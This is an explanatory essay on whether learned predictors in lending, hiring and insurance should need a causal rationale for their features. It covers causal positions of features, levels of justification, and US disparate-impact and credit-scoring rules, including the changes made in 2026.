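# Should deploying a learned predictor require a causal rationale for its features?

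## What would it mean to require a causal rationale for a feature?

A learned predictor is a statistical model, fitted to past data, that estimates an unknown outcome from known inputs. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and AI companies to flag harmful requests to their chatbots. Developers usually judge a predictor by how often its estimates are right on cases that were not used to fit it. A predictor can pass that test even if nobody, including its developers, can explain why its inputs are associated with the outcome. Rules in employment, credit, insurance and medicine have at times required more than accuracy, though US agencies withdrew or narrowed several of those rules in 2026. Such a rule could require a causal rationale, which is a stated and supported account of how an input comes to be linked with the outcome.

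### A loan example

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans and wants to predict default, the target, from three inputs, or features: the applicant's income, whether they missed a utility bill in the past year, and the brand of phone they used to apply. The lender fits its predictor to 7,000 of the loans and sets the other 3,000 aside. Accuracy on those 3,000, called held-out accuracy, helps detect whether the predictor has merely memorised its data. Suppose also that, given one loan that ended in default and one that did not, the predictor correctly identifies the defaulter three times in four.

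Income influences default because a borrower with a low income has less to pay with. A missed utility bill predicts default mostly because the two share causes, such as an illness in the family or a habit of leaving letters unopened. The lender knows nothing about how phone brand relates to default except that owners of one brand default more often.

Now the maker of the expensive phone releases a cheap model. Owning the brand is no longer a good indicator of a person's finances, but the predictor still gives people credit for it. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a predictor was fitted on and the data it meets in use. Testing on the 3,000 held-out loans could not reveal the problem, because they came from the same period as the other 7,000.

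The type of phone a customer uses can help predict whether they will pay. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and collects payment later. Across 254,819 purchases, 1.79% of customers on Android devices defaulted, compared with 1.07% on Apple's iOS. A model using only ten digital traces, including device, email provider, hour of purchase and a typing error in the email address, ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random payer 69.6% of the time. The figure was 68.3% for the credit bureau's score and 73.6% for the two combined. The difference between devices may reflect income, since owning an iOS device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners, but people who care about status may also prefer iPhones, and Berg and colleagues declined to single out one explanation.

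### Where a feature can stand

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates the third-factor case with a barometer, whose mercury drops before a storm. Falling air pressure causes both the drop and the storm, and the barometer has no effect on the weather.

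A feature can be causally related to the target in three ways. It may be a cause of the target, as income is a cause of default. It may be an effect, as a debt collector's call is an effect of default. A lender that finds such calls in its records should leave them out, since they come after the event it wants to forecast. Or the feature and the target may have a common cause, as with the missed bill.

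One effect of a common cause can be a strong predictor of another. In Reichenbach's example, which the encyclopedia works through, the leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were unconnected, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. Learning that the man is ill therefore raises the chance that the lady is ill from 17% to about 43%, though neither infects the other. For someone who already knows that the food was bad, her chance stays at 80% whether or not he is ill. Philosophers say that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. Similarly, a lender who could observe the family illness directly would have less use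 for the utility bill.

A feature in the fourth position lines up with the target only by luck, which can happen because developers see a finite sample. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) give a regression in which one feature gets a weight of 1, give or take 0.001, and another a weight of 4, give or take 10. The second weight is larger but mostly noise, so a forecaster would do better to shrink it, perhaps to zero.

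Testing on held-out data filters out chance correlations fairly well, because a fluke in 7,000 loans seldom recurs in 3,000 others. It doesn't show whether a feature is a cause of the outcome, an effect of it, or another effect of the same cause, since all three can produce the same correlation in both parts of the data. A real feature can also fit more than one of these descriptions. A missed bill may share a cause with a missed loan payment and also contribute to it, because the late fee leaves less money for next month's payment.

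### Five levels of justification

Requiring "a reason" for a feature could mean very different amounts of work. The table lists five levels of this requirement and, for each, the paper that would satisfy it for the phone brand.

| Level | What the developer shows | What would satisfy it for phone brand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy only | The predictor does well on held-out cases | A test report on loans left out of the fitting |
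| 2. Plausible link | A sensible reader can see why the feature might bear on the target | A paragraph arguing that owners of dear phones have money to spare |
| 3. Measurement evidence | The feature measures what the developer takes it to measure | A study matching phone brand against recorded income |
| 4. Stated causal position | Where the feature stands relative to the target, and what would break the link | A causal diagram with income behind both phone and default, evidence for each arrow, and a note that a cheap new model would undo it |
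| 5. Evidence from intervention | Changing one thing changes another | A trial that hands out phones, or cash, at random and follows repayment |

A plausible link between a feature and an outcome is easy to come up with. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, find that "causal" in American credit regulation has often meant a strong correlation with an intuitive story attached. They point out that the story can be added after the fact. If a model found a link between breakfast and repayment, someone could suggest that coffee drinkers are more alert and so pay on time. A level 2 rule therefore excludes only features for which nobody can think of a story, unless it requires developers to write the story down before they look at the data.

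Measurement evidence shows only how well a feature tracks what it is meant to represent. Institutions cannot directly measure much of what they care about, such as academic success or quality of care. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how organisations use imperfect proxies instead, such as graduation or hospital readmission. They discuss prediction targets, but features have the same problem. The finding about iOS and income is measurement evidence, since it supports treating the phone as a sign of income but doesn't show whether income explains the link between the phone and default.

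Stating a causal rationale for a feature can show when a pattern would stop holding. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals were more likely to send asthma patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A diagram of the causal path from asthma to readmission would have had to include the hospital's decision to send them there, and a reader could see that using the prediction to send those patients home would remove the treatment that lowered their risk.

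For level 5, the standard definition compares two outcomes for the same person: Y(1), the outcome with some change made, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the population. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so estimating the effect requires assumptions, which Liu and colleagues list. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Every kind of person must have had some chance of receiving each treatment. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment must be as good as randomly assigned. A randomised trial meets this last assumption by design, while researchers using existing records can only argue that it holds.

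In the loan example, a trial that gave some borrowers extra cash could confirm that income affects default. Giving some of them new iPhones would probably not change how often they default, and the phone would remain as good a predictor as before. The levels rank features by how much a developer has established about their link to the outcome, not by how useful they are. At the furniture shop, 5.09% of customers who mistyped their email address defaulted, compared with 0.88% of the rest, though no experiment has tested whether mistyping affects default.

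### Why accuracy alone often looks like enough

The best-known argument for stopping at level 1 comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who contrast two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain before deciding whether to pay for one, but someone who sees clouds needs only a good forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

They put this in a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff splits into two parts:

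dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision at a given level of rain, and computing it requires a prediction of Y. The second contains ∂Y/∂X₀, the decision's effect on the rain, which requires causal inference to estimate. A rain dance can keep people dry only by changing whether it rains, so its first term is zero. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so the second term is zero and the decision depends only on the forecast. The predictor's weights therefore need not be causal in the umbrella case.

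They use the example of hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Patients take months to benefit from the operation, so it is futile for someone who will die within the year. They fitted a model to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims without justifying each one separately, and tested it on 32,695 others. In their simulation, giving the operations of the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk of death to eligible patients at lower risk would avert 10,512 futile operations and free $158 million a year for people who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died within the year. They list lenders' judgments of creditworthiness as a similar problem.

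Wang and colleagues reply that umbrella problems are rare. In their survey of deployed systems, they found no case where a decision-maker could identify the best action without causal modelling. The surgery model predicts who will die, and using it to decide who gets a new hip requires assuming that patients at equal risk would benefit equally. Kleinberg and colleagues had checked signs of need, such as visits for joint pain, and found that these varied little with predicted risk. In lending, a lender who raises the interest rate because of a prediction can make repayment less likely.

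Liu and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows that the action works for nearly everyone. Cash grants to people at risk of homelessness in Los Angeles might meet this condition, if the grants are effective enough. An American programme that sent unemployed people to compulsory job services did not meet it. The programme picked the people who a model predicted would stay on benefits longest, but the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

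This dispute is about how the decision affects the target, not how a feature is linked to the target. A lender worried about interest rates could run a trial of different rates, estimate the effect for each type of borrower, and sort borrowers into types by phone brand without explaining why phone brand matters. So even where the objection to umbrella reasoning succeeds, it does not create a duty to explain features. The furniture shop is close to a true umbrella case anyway, because it could not vary its prices with a customer's creditworthiness and used the prediction only to decide who could pay by invoice.

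A weaker point in the umbrella argument is Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If it does, using an unexplained feature doesn't reduce accuracy. But accuracy may fall considerably if phones get cheaper, or if applicants learn that the lender looks at phones and borrow a friend's. Berg and colleagues themselves note that customers may change their behaviour once lenders use their digital traces. An applicant who raises her income becomes a better risk, while one who borrows a phone only looks like one. Whether causal features are generally more reliable when the distribution shifts is partly a theoretical question (the invariance argument) and partly an experimental one.

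### Symptoms have a rationale too

A feature can have a causal rationale without causing the outcome, because it may be an effect of the outcome. Doctors infer a disease from a rash or a fever that the disease produces, so a rule that allowed only causes would exclude the symptoms that diagnosis depends on. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine learning tasks likewise involve inferring causes from effects. Some researchers do advise keeping only causes. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024), which covers clinical prediction models, describes one such method and another that keeps both the causes and the consequences of the outcome.

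*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that could serve as a model for a level 4 document. Its diagram for skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms. A hospital wants to use a predictor developed on one group of patients for another group with different skin tones. One symptom presents differently in the new group, and the diagram marks it as unsafe. The other may present the same way in both groups, and if it does, a predictor that uses it together with the causes can beat one that uses the causes alone. The diagram is useful because it shows which links to distrust under which change, and a blanket ban on effect features would discard that information.

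### Reliability and what people are owed

Someone may demand a causal rationale because they think predictors that have one fail less often. Trials of predictors in new places and later years can test that claim. Or they may think that a person refused a loan or a job is entitled to a reason, even if the predictor never fails.

A causal rationale for a feature can also be a reason not to use it, as with medical debt in credit reports. Kesari and Verstraete think medical debt probably does predict default, and a simple explanation is that someone who cannot pay a hospital may not be able to pay for a car. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule to remove medical bills from credit reports, but a federal court vacated it that July. The bureau disputed the predictive value of medical debt, and bankers disputed the bureau's reading of the evidence. But the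 director's stated reason for the rule was that people who get sick should not see their finances upended. On that view, the causal explanation counts against the feature because it traces default to bad luck. The rationale gives the public something to object to, whether or not it improves the forecast.

Wang and colleagues argue from the perspective of the person being judged. They want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful, and they doubt that any patient could contest a decision based on 3,305 inputs. Neither better accuracy nor evidence that unexplained features remain as reliable under distribution shift as explained ones would answer that objection, though such evidence would remove most of the reliability argument for requiring a causal rationale.

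## What must an employer show about a hiring test?

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971 it has also covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages one of those groups. If an employer's screening model has no disparate impact, the employer can use any neutral feature without giving a reason. Otherwise, the employer must show that the screen relates to the job, which for most of the past fifty years has usually meant producing data. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the US government on the law, rejected that reading in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* and proposed a standard that employers can meet with a sensible-sounding reason.

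### Griggs, Albemarle and the 1991 Act

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests from anyone it hired outside its labouring department. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had not properly studied whether either requirement predicted good work. A vice-president testified that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, but employees who had never met them still did their jobs satisfactorily. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement had a significant relation to job performance. The Court required evidence of that relation, and the vice-president had offered only a plausible link, which is level 2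 on the scale of justification.

*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) showed how closely the Court would examine that evidence. Shortly before trial, a paper mill hired an industrial psychologist to compare workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them in ten groups of jobs. The Court objected that the scores tracked the rankings in only some groups, that the supervisors had no clear standard for ranking people, that the study concentrated on senior jobs, and that its subjects were experienced and mostly white while the applicants often were neither. The mill had defined its target poorly and studied the wrong population. The Court did not fault the mill for being unable to explain why good scores went with good work.

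In 1989, the Supreme Court's decision in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* made these cases harder for workers to win. The employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, the challenger must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

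The Act defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity". It lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the challenger shows that its elements cannot be separated. If a court did this for a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score, the employer would have to defend the score but not each feature.

### Three kinds of validity

Employers have mostly relied on the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) to decide what evidence is sufficient. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines together, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. When they announced the guidelines in the Federal Register (1978), the agencies stated the basic principle that a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. As a rule of thumb, they treat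 a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose an insurer uses a model to screen résumés for data-entry clerks, and one of the model's features is whether the applicant writes dates in full ("3 March 2021") or gives only the year. This is a mined feature, meaning that the model selected it because it predicted well, with no prior theory. For simplicity, suppose this feature alone decides who passes, and that 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants write full dates. The ratio of the two pass rates is 0.7, below four-fifths, so the insurer has to validate the screen. The Guidelines allow three ways to do so.

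To show **criterion-related validity**, an employer needs data showing that the procedure "is predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The insurer could count errors per thousand records among its present clerks and compare those who wrote full dates with those who did not. Under the Guidelines, a relationship is generally acceptable if it would arise by chance no more than one time in twenty. The employer normally also needs a job analysis, a study of what the work involves, but can skip the full version for outcomes such as error rate, output, lateness and length of service if it can show that the outcome matters. The insurer therefore has to show that the error rate matters, but not why people who write full dates make fewer errors.

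The one-in-twenty standard becomes easier to meet as the data grow. For a correlation r among n workers, the usual test statistic is

t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and the result counts as significant when t is above roughly 2. With 200 clerks, r has to reach about 0.14. With 10,000 it has to reach only 0.02, and at that level the date format accounts for 0.04% of the variation in errors. Searching adds another problem, since a developer who tries 1,000 worthless features can expect about 50 to pass by luck.

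Under the Guidelines, a low correlation from a large study gets close review if the screen has a large adverse impact. Employers who try many measures and keep a few should also guard against chance findings by using a large sample or cross-validation, which is essentially the held-out test that developers of learned predictors already run.

To show **content validity**, an employer needs data showing that the test's content is "representative of important aspects of performance on the job". A typing exercise on the insurer's own forms would qualify. The employer uses a job analysis to identify the important work behaviours and their relative importance, then shows that the test samples them. It does not have to show that scores correlate with later performance. The résumé date format fails because clerks copy records and do not write résumés. The insurer also could not present full dates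 as a sample of carefulness, because the Guidelines do not accept this method for traits such as personality, intelligence or common sense.

**Construct validity** consists of data showing that the procedure measures "the degree to which candidates have identifiable characteristics" that are important for doing the job well. The insurer would have to name and define such a characteristic, perhaps attention to detail, and show by job analysis that it underlies accurate clerical work. It would need evidence that writing full dates reflects attention to detail, for instance from the same people's scores on an established proofreading test. It would also need at least one criterion-related study linking the characteristic to work behaviour. The Guidelines describe this as an extensive and arduous effort. If applicants write full dates because a college careers office gave them a template, writing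 full dates should have little connection to proofreading scores, and the feature would fail as a measure of attention to detail even if it still predicted errors for some other reason.

Construct validity therefore requires level 3, measurement evidence, and part of level 4, a stated causal position. The employer must explain what connects the feature to the target, but not what would break that connection, and doesn't have to show that making clerks more attentive would reduce their errors. The employer can also avoid this by choosing a criterion-related study, which is usually easier for a company with thousands of performance records. In practice, the Guidelines require a mined feature to be carefully tested for accuracy against a defensible target.

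### Should a correlation be enough for a mined feature?

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argued that this leaves Title VII poorly equipped for learned models. Data mining finds correlations with a chosen outcome, so if predicting that outcome makes a practice job related, almost any competently built model will pass. A challenger could then contest only whether the outcome matters to the job. Yet the correlation may reflect past prejudice, discrimination by other institutions or flaws in the data. They concluded that the law would appear to permit such models unless someone had a practical way to show that the correlations were spurious.

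Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argued that defending a mined feature by citing its correlation is circular. A hiring test used to start as someone's idea about the job, and a correlation was independent evidence for that idea. A mined feature is in the model because of the correlation, so citing it again adds very little. Kim proposed reading Title VII as a direct ban on what she calls classification bias, the use of sorting schemes that worsen disadvantage tied to protected characteristics. On this view, the employer would have to show that its model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or bias in the data do not explain its results.

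The charge of circularity is strongest when the employer cites the same data that produced the feature. A second sample of clerks could have contradicted the finding about dates, so if the finding holds there, that is evidence that the relationship exists. But it does not show that the relationship is the one the employer wants, because a test can keep predicting a badly chosen outcome in any number of new samples.

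Suppose the insurer had used supervisors' ratings instead of error counts, and that it had equal numbers of Black and white clerks who did equally good work. The supervisors are biased and give white clerks an average of 4 out of 5 and Black clerks an average of 3. As among the applicants, 60% of white clerks and 42% of Black clerks write full dates. White clerks therefore make up 59% of those who write full dates and 41% of those who don't, so clerks who write full dates have an average rating of 3.59, and the others 3.41. The date format predicts ratings although it has nothing to do with how well anyone works. A held-out sample from the same office would confirm the result, because the same supervisors rated those clerks too.

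Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017) wrote *Incomprehensible Discrimination* as the judgment of an imaginary court on a model of this sort, which predicts a legitimate goal and has a disparate impact. They were a little more optimistic than Barocas and Selbst that existing doctrine could handle such models. Their court required the employer to explain why the model's scores correlate with job performance, as well as show that they do. This comes close to requiring a causal rationale, and it would stop the insurer, who has no explanation to give. But replacing the ratings with error counts would also stop the insurer, because it would remove the false correlation without anyone needing a theory about dates.

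*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that an algorithm can be easier to examine for discrimination than a human manager, if the law makes developers keep records. An investigator can ask why the developer chose the outcome to predict, the candidate inputs and the training sample, and can run the model on altered data to see what changes. The investigator can do both without explaining the weight the model gives each feature.

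Selbst and Barocas took a somewhat similar position in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguished models that people cannot follow from models whose rules people can follow but find strange. A rule about date formats is the second kind, since it is easy to understand but nobody can say why it works. They noted that people tend to judge such rules by intuition, which is a poor guide because machine learning is valued for finding what intuition misses. They recommended asking how and why the developers built the model as they did.

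The writers disagree partly because they worry about different failures. Examining the target and the sample would catch biased ratings, probably the most serious danger in hiring, and doesn't require a causal rationale for every input. But the insurer still wouldn't know when the date format will stop being predictive, for example once a popular résumé program starts filling in full dates automatically. It also wouldn't have a reason related to data entry to give the rejected applicant.

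### The June 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel considered a different objection, that validation is too burdensome for employers. It counted the items of documentation that the Guidelines label "essential" and found 34 for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. These include a full description of how the employer measured job performance, and the averages and spreads of all the scores. The office called the rules labyrinthine and cited the law professor Gail Heriot, who thinks the typical employer finds them incomprehensible. The criterion-related study has the longest list, even though it needs the least theory. Much of that list is ordinary statistical reporting, which would be harder for a small firm with a paper test than for a company that already logs its model's results.

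The office's constitutional argument starts from the premise that nearly every hiring criterion has a disparate impact on some group. If a criterion is difficult to justify, the office argued, employers will protect themselves by adjusting their results by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven's fire department threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The office concluded that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

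The opinion sets a new standard for the employer's defence. It presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. The Justice Department said in its announcement that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion also demands more of challengers, who must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. They lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

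The change requires a plausible link instead of measured validity. The insurer could say that people who write full dates are careful and that clerks need to be careful, without measuring clerks' errors. A feature that predicts performance but has no causal explanation would presumably pass too, since the prediction is evidence that the screen helps. The diploma and the aptitude tests in *Griggs* now belong to categories that the office presumes to be job related. The office reconciles this with the case by pointing to signs of discriminatory intent, such as the company's segregated jobs and its introduction of a new test on the day that Title VII took effect.

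A low standard makes some sense if the purpose is to detect motive, because an employer with an ordinary business reason is less likely to be hiding a racial one. It works badly for learned models. Nobody at the insurer had a reason for using the date format, so an inquiry into motive would find nothing even if the feature were useless and excluded thousands of qualified people.

A group of former EEOC officials and practitioners replied on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, they argued that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They said that the office relied on a concurring opinion in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offered no evidence that the established rule pushes employers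 into decisions based on race. They also warned that the new standard would let employers use AI tools without validating them against the job's requirements. The signatories included Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the current administration changed course. Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) says that one legal question applies to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

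SIOP (2025), the professional society for industrial psychologists in the United States, defended the Guidelines before the opinion came out, warning that without such a framework "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager takes it to mean. It cited 85 years of research to support the claim that well-designed, validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. Gains like these give employers a good reason to validate their tests even without a regulation, and the research doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having one.

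### What is still in force

The federal government changed its own hiring rules first. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from federal personnel regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* gives the effective date as July 31, 2026. OPM kept the requirement that federal selection methods be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. Federal agencies must therefore still study a job before they test for it, which is more than the Justice Department's standard would require of a private company.

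The EEOC has moved more slowly. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the related duty to keep records. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that a rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December, so the Guidelines appear to remain in place, though the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, no longer defends them. On October 28 the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. Under the commission's plan for the Guidelines, other agencies could keep applying them, and the Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in June.

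Neither the opinion nor a rescission changes the statute. Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not bind federal courts and that rejected applicants can still sue. An employer would still have to prove that its screen is job related and consistent with business necessity, but there would be no agreed way to prove it. According to National Law Review, it is an open question whether judges will keep treating the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive.

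Some courts have required more than a correlation. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court reviewed a Philadelphia transit police test that required applicants to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The force argued that fitter officers perform better. The court held that this would not be enough, because a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The force later produced evidence that met this standard and kept the test. Under a similar ruling, the insurer would have to show that people who write only the year are unlikely to make adequate clerks, which a correlation of 0.02 could not do.

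State and local rules add further duties. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but the city does not require evidence that the tool predicts job performance. The insurer could publish its ratio of 0.7 and comply with the audit rule without checking whether the date format is related to errors.

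## What must a lender or insurer show about a scoring variable?

An American employer has to defend a hiring screen only if it has a disparate impact. A lender must give every applicant it turns down the specific reasons, and bank supervisors have also asked lenders how they chose their variables. Insurers must show state regulators that their prices follow expected costs. None of these regimes has required proof that a variable causes the outcome, but several have called for an understandable connection between the two. In 2026, federal agencies withdrew the clearest such request in lending.

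### Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, distinguishes a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" from a "judgmental system", which is any other way of evaluating applicants, including a loan officer's intuition.

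A scoring system must meet four conditions to qualify for the first label. Its data must come from comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable preceding period. Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts. The developer must build and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to keep it predictive.

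The loan predictor that uses income, a missed utility bill and the brand of the applicant's phone could meet all four conditions. None of them concerns why a variable predicts default, so together they amount to level 1, accuracy only. They are a fairly good version of level 1, because periodic revalidation would eventually show if phone brand had stopped predicting default.

A lender may use a scoring system that does not qualify as statistically sound. The main consequence is that the lender cannot score an applicant's age. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explained the difference to them in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). A statistically sound system may use age as a predictive variable, provided that it does not treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably because of their age. A judgmental system may consider age only to help interpret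 other information, such as how long the applicant has held a job. The regulation therefore lets lenders use a sensitive variable if the system has been validated, without a theory of why age predicts repayment.

The second condition also lets the lender choose which outcome to predict. The OCC described a bank that scores applicants twice, once for credit risk and once for how likely they are to carry a large unpaid balance from month to month. Such a bank will probably refuse some very safe applicants, because people who clear their card every month pay no interest, and accept some riskier ones who carry a balance. A variable could therefore be well supported as a predictor of profit even though it predicts default poorly.

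### Reasons for a refusal

When a lender denies credit, Regulation B also requires it to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its relationship to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

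The commentary suggests two ways to find the reasons for a denial in a points system. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 75: 40 points for income, 30 for utility bills and 5 for the phone. The first method compares her with applicants who only just passed. If they averaged 42, 33 and 16 points, her largest shortfall is 11 points on the phone, and the letter should list "type of phone used to apply" first. The second method compares her with all applicants. If they averaged 55, 34 and 17, her largest shortfall is 15 points on income, so the letter should list income first. Both answers describe the same model accurately, and the lender may use either method.

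The duty to give reasons therefore requires a lender to describe the predictor. A defender of causal rationales might welcome the side effects, because applicants can challenge factual mistakes and lenders may drop variables they would be embarrassed to name in a letter. But an applicant who reads "type of phone" does not learn why the type of phone predicts default, or whether a different phone would make her more likely to repay.

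### The OCC's "understandable relationship"

The OCC went further in a passage on disparate impact in an appendix to the 1997 bulletin. A bank had to justify any variable with a disparate impact by business necessity. The OCC would accept the justification without further scrutiny if the variable was statistically related to loan performance and had "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

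This test was a safe harbour, so a variable that nobody could explain wasn't illegal, but the bank might have to defend it in some other way. The test applied only where there was a disparate impact, and the bulletin left open who had to understand the relationship and what would count as understanding it. Phone brand would probably have passed, because the test required a plausible link (level 2).

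Elsewhere in the same document, the OCC was wary of intuition. Bank staff sometimes overrule a score on what the bulletin called "gut feeling", and the OCC wanted banks to count these overrides, track how the loans performed and phase out overrides that did not demonstrably work. It also planned to look closely at any bank that replaced a variable that a vendor had found predictive. A bank could use human judgment to help defend a variable that had statistical support, but it needed evidence that the judgment worked before using it to replace such a variable.

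The bulletin also shows that testing is slow. A borrower's quality normally takes 18 to 24 months to show, and a replacement model takes another 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. In the meantime, a model can pass a common test while losses rise. The OCC gave the example of a score of 200 that used to mean 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30. If the odds halve at every score, the model still ranks borrowers correctly, and its developers will often call it valid, but the share of bad accounts at a score of 200 has risen from 1.6% to 3.2%.

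Banks can see some changes sooner. The OCC recommended reports that compare new applicants with those in the development data. In the loan example, such a report would show within weeks that many more applicants own the expensive brand, but not whether these applicants are worse risks. A lender that had recorded that it uses phone brand as a sign of income would know to check their incomes without waiting two years for defaults. This is perhaps the best practical argument for a rationale in lending, though it depends on the rationale being correct.

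### What conceptual soundness asks for now

Supervisors also worry that a bad model can cost a bank money, whether or not it discriminates. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out three parts of validation: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of forecasts with outcomes. For conceptual soundness, banks were to document a model's design, theory and logic, generally with support from published research and sound industry practice. They were also to review the evidence for the variables they had selected and compare their approach with alternative theories.

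In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC instructed developers to identify, justify and document any proxy they used. For a phone standing in for income, this comes close to requiring level 3, measurement evidence. The agencies also warned that good results on held-out data were no substitute for back-testing, in which the bank checks forecasts against outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Testing on the 3,000 held-out loans in the example would not have counted as back-testing. The guidance did not require developers to show that a variable was a cause of default.

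On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 document and the 1997 bulletin, including the bulletin's appendix with the "understandable relationship" test. The OCC cited supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. It described the 1997 bulletin only as a discussion of credit score modelling practices and gave no separate reason for dropping the fair-lending test.

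The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps conceptual soundness as a part of validation, but its passage on conceptual soundness no longer mentions published research or evidence for the variables selected. Validators assess and document the model's construction, the tests run during development, and the model's design, including its main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. The guidance suggests that evaluating the theory may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for others.

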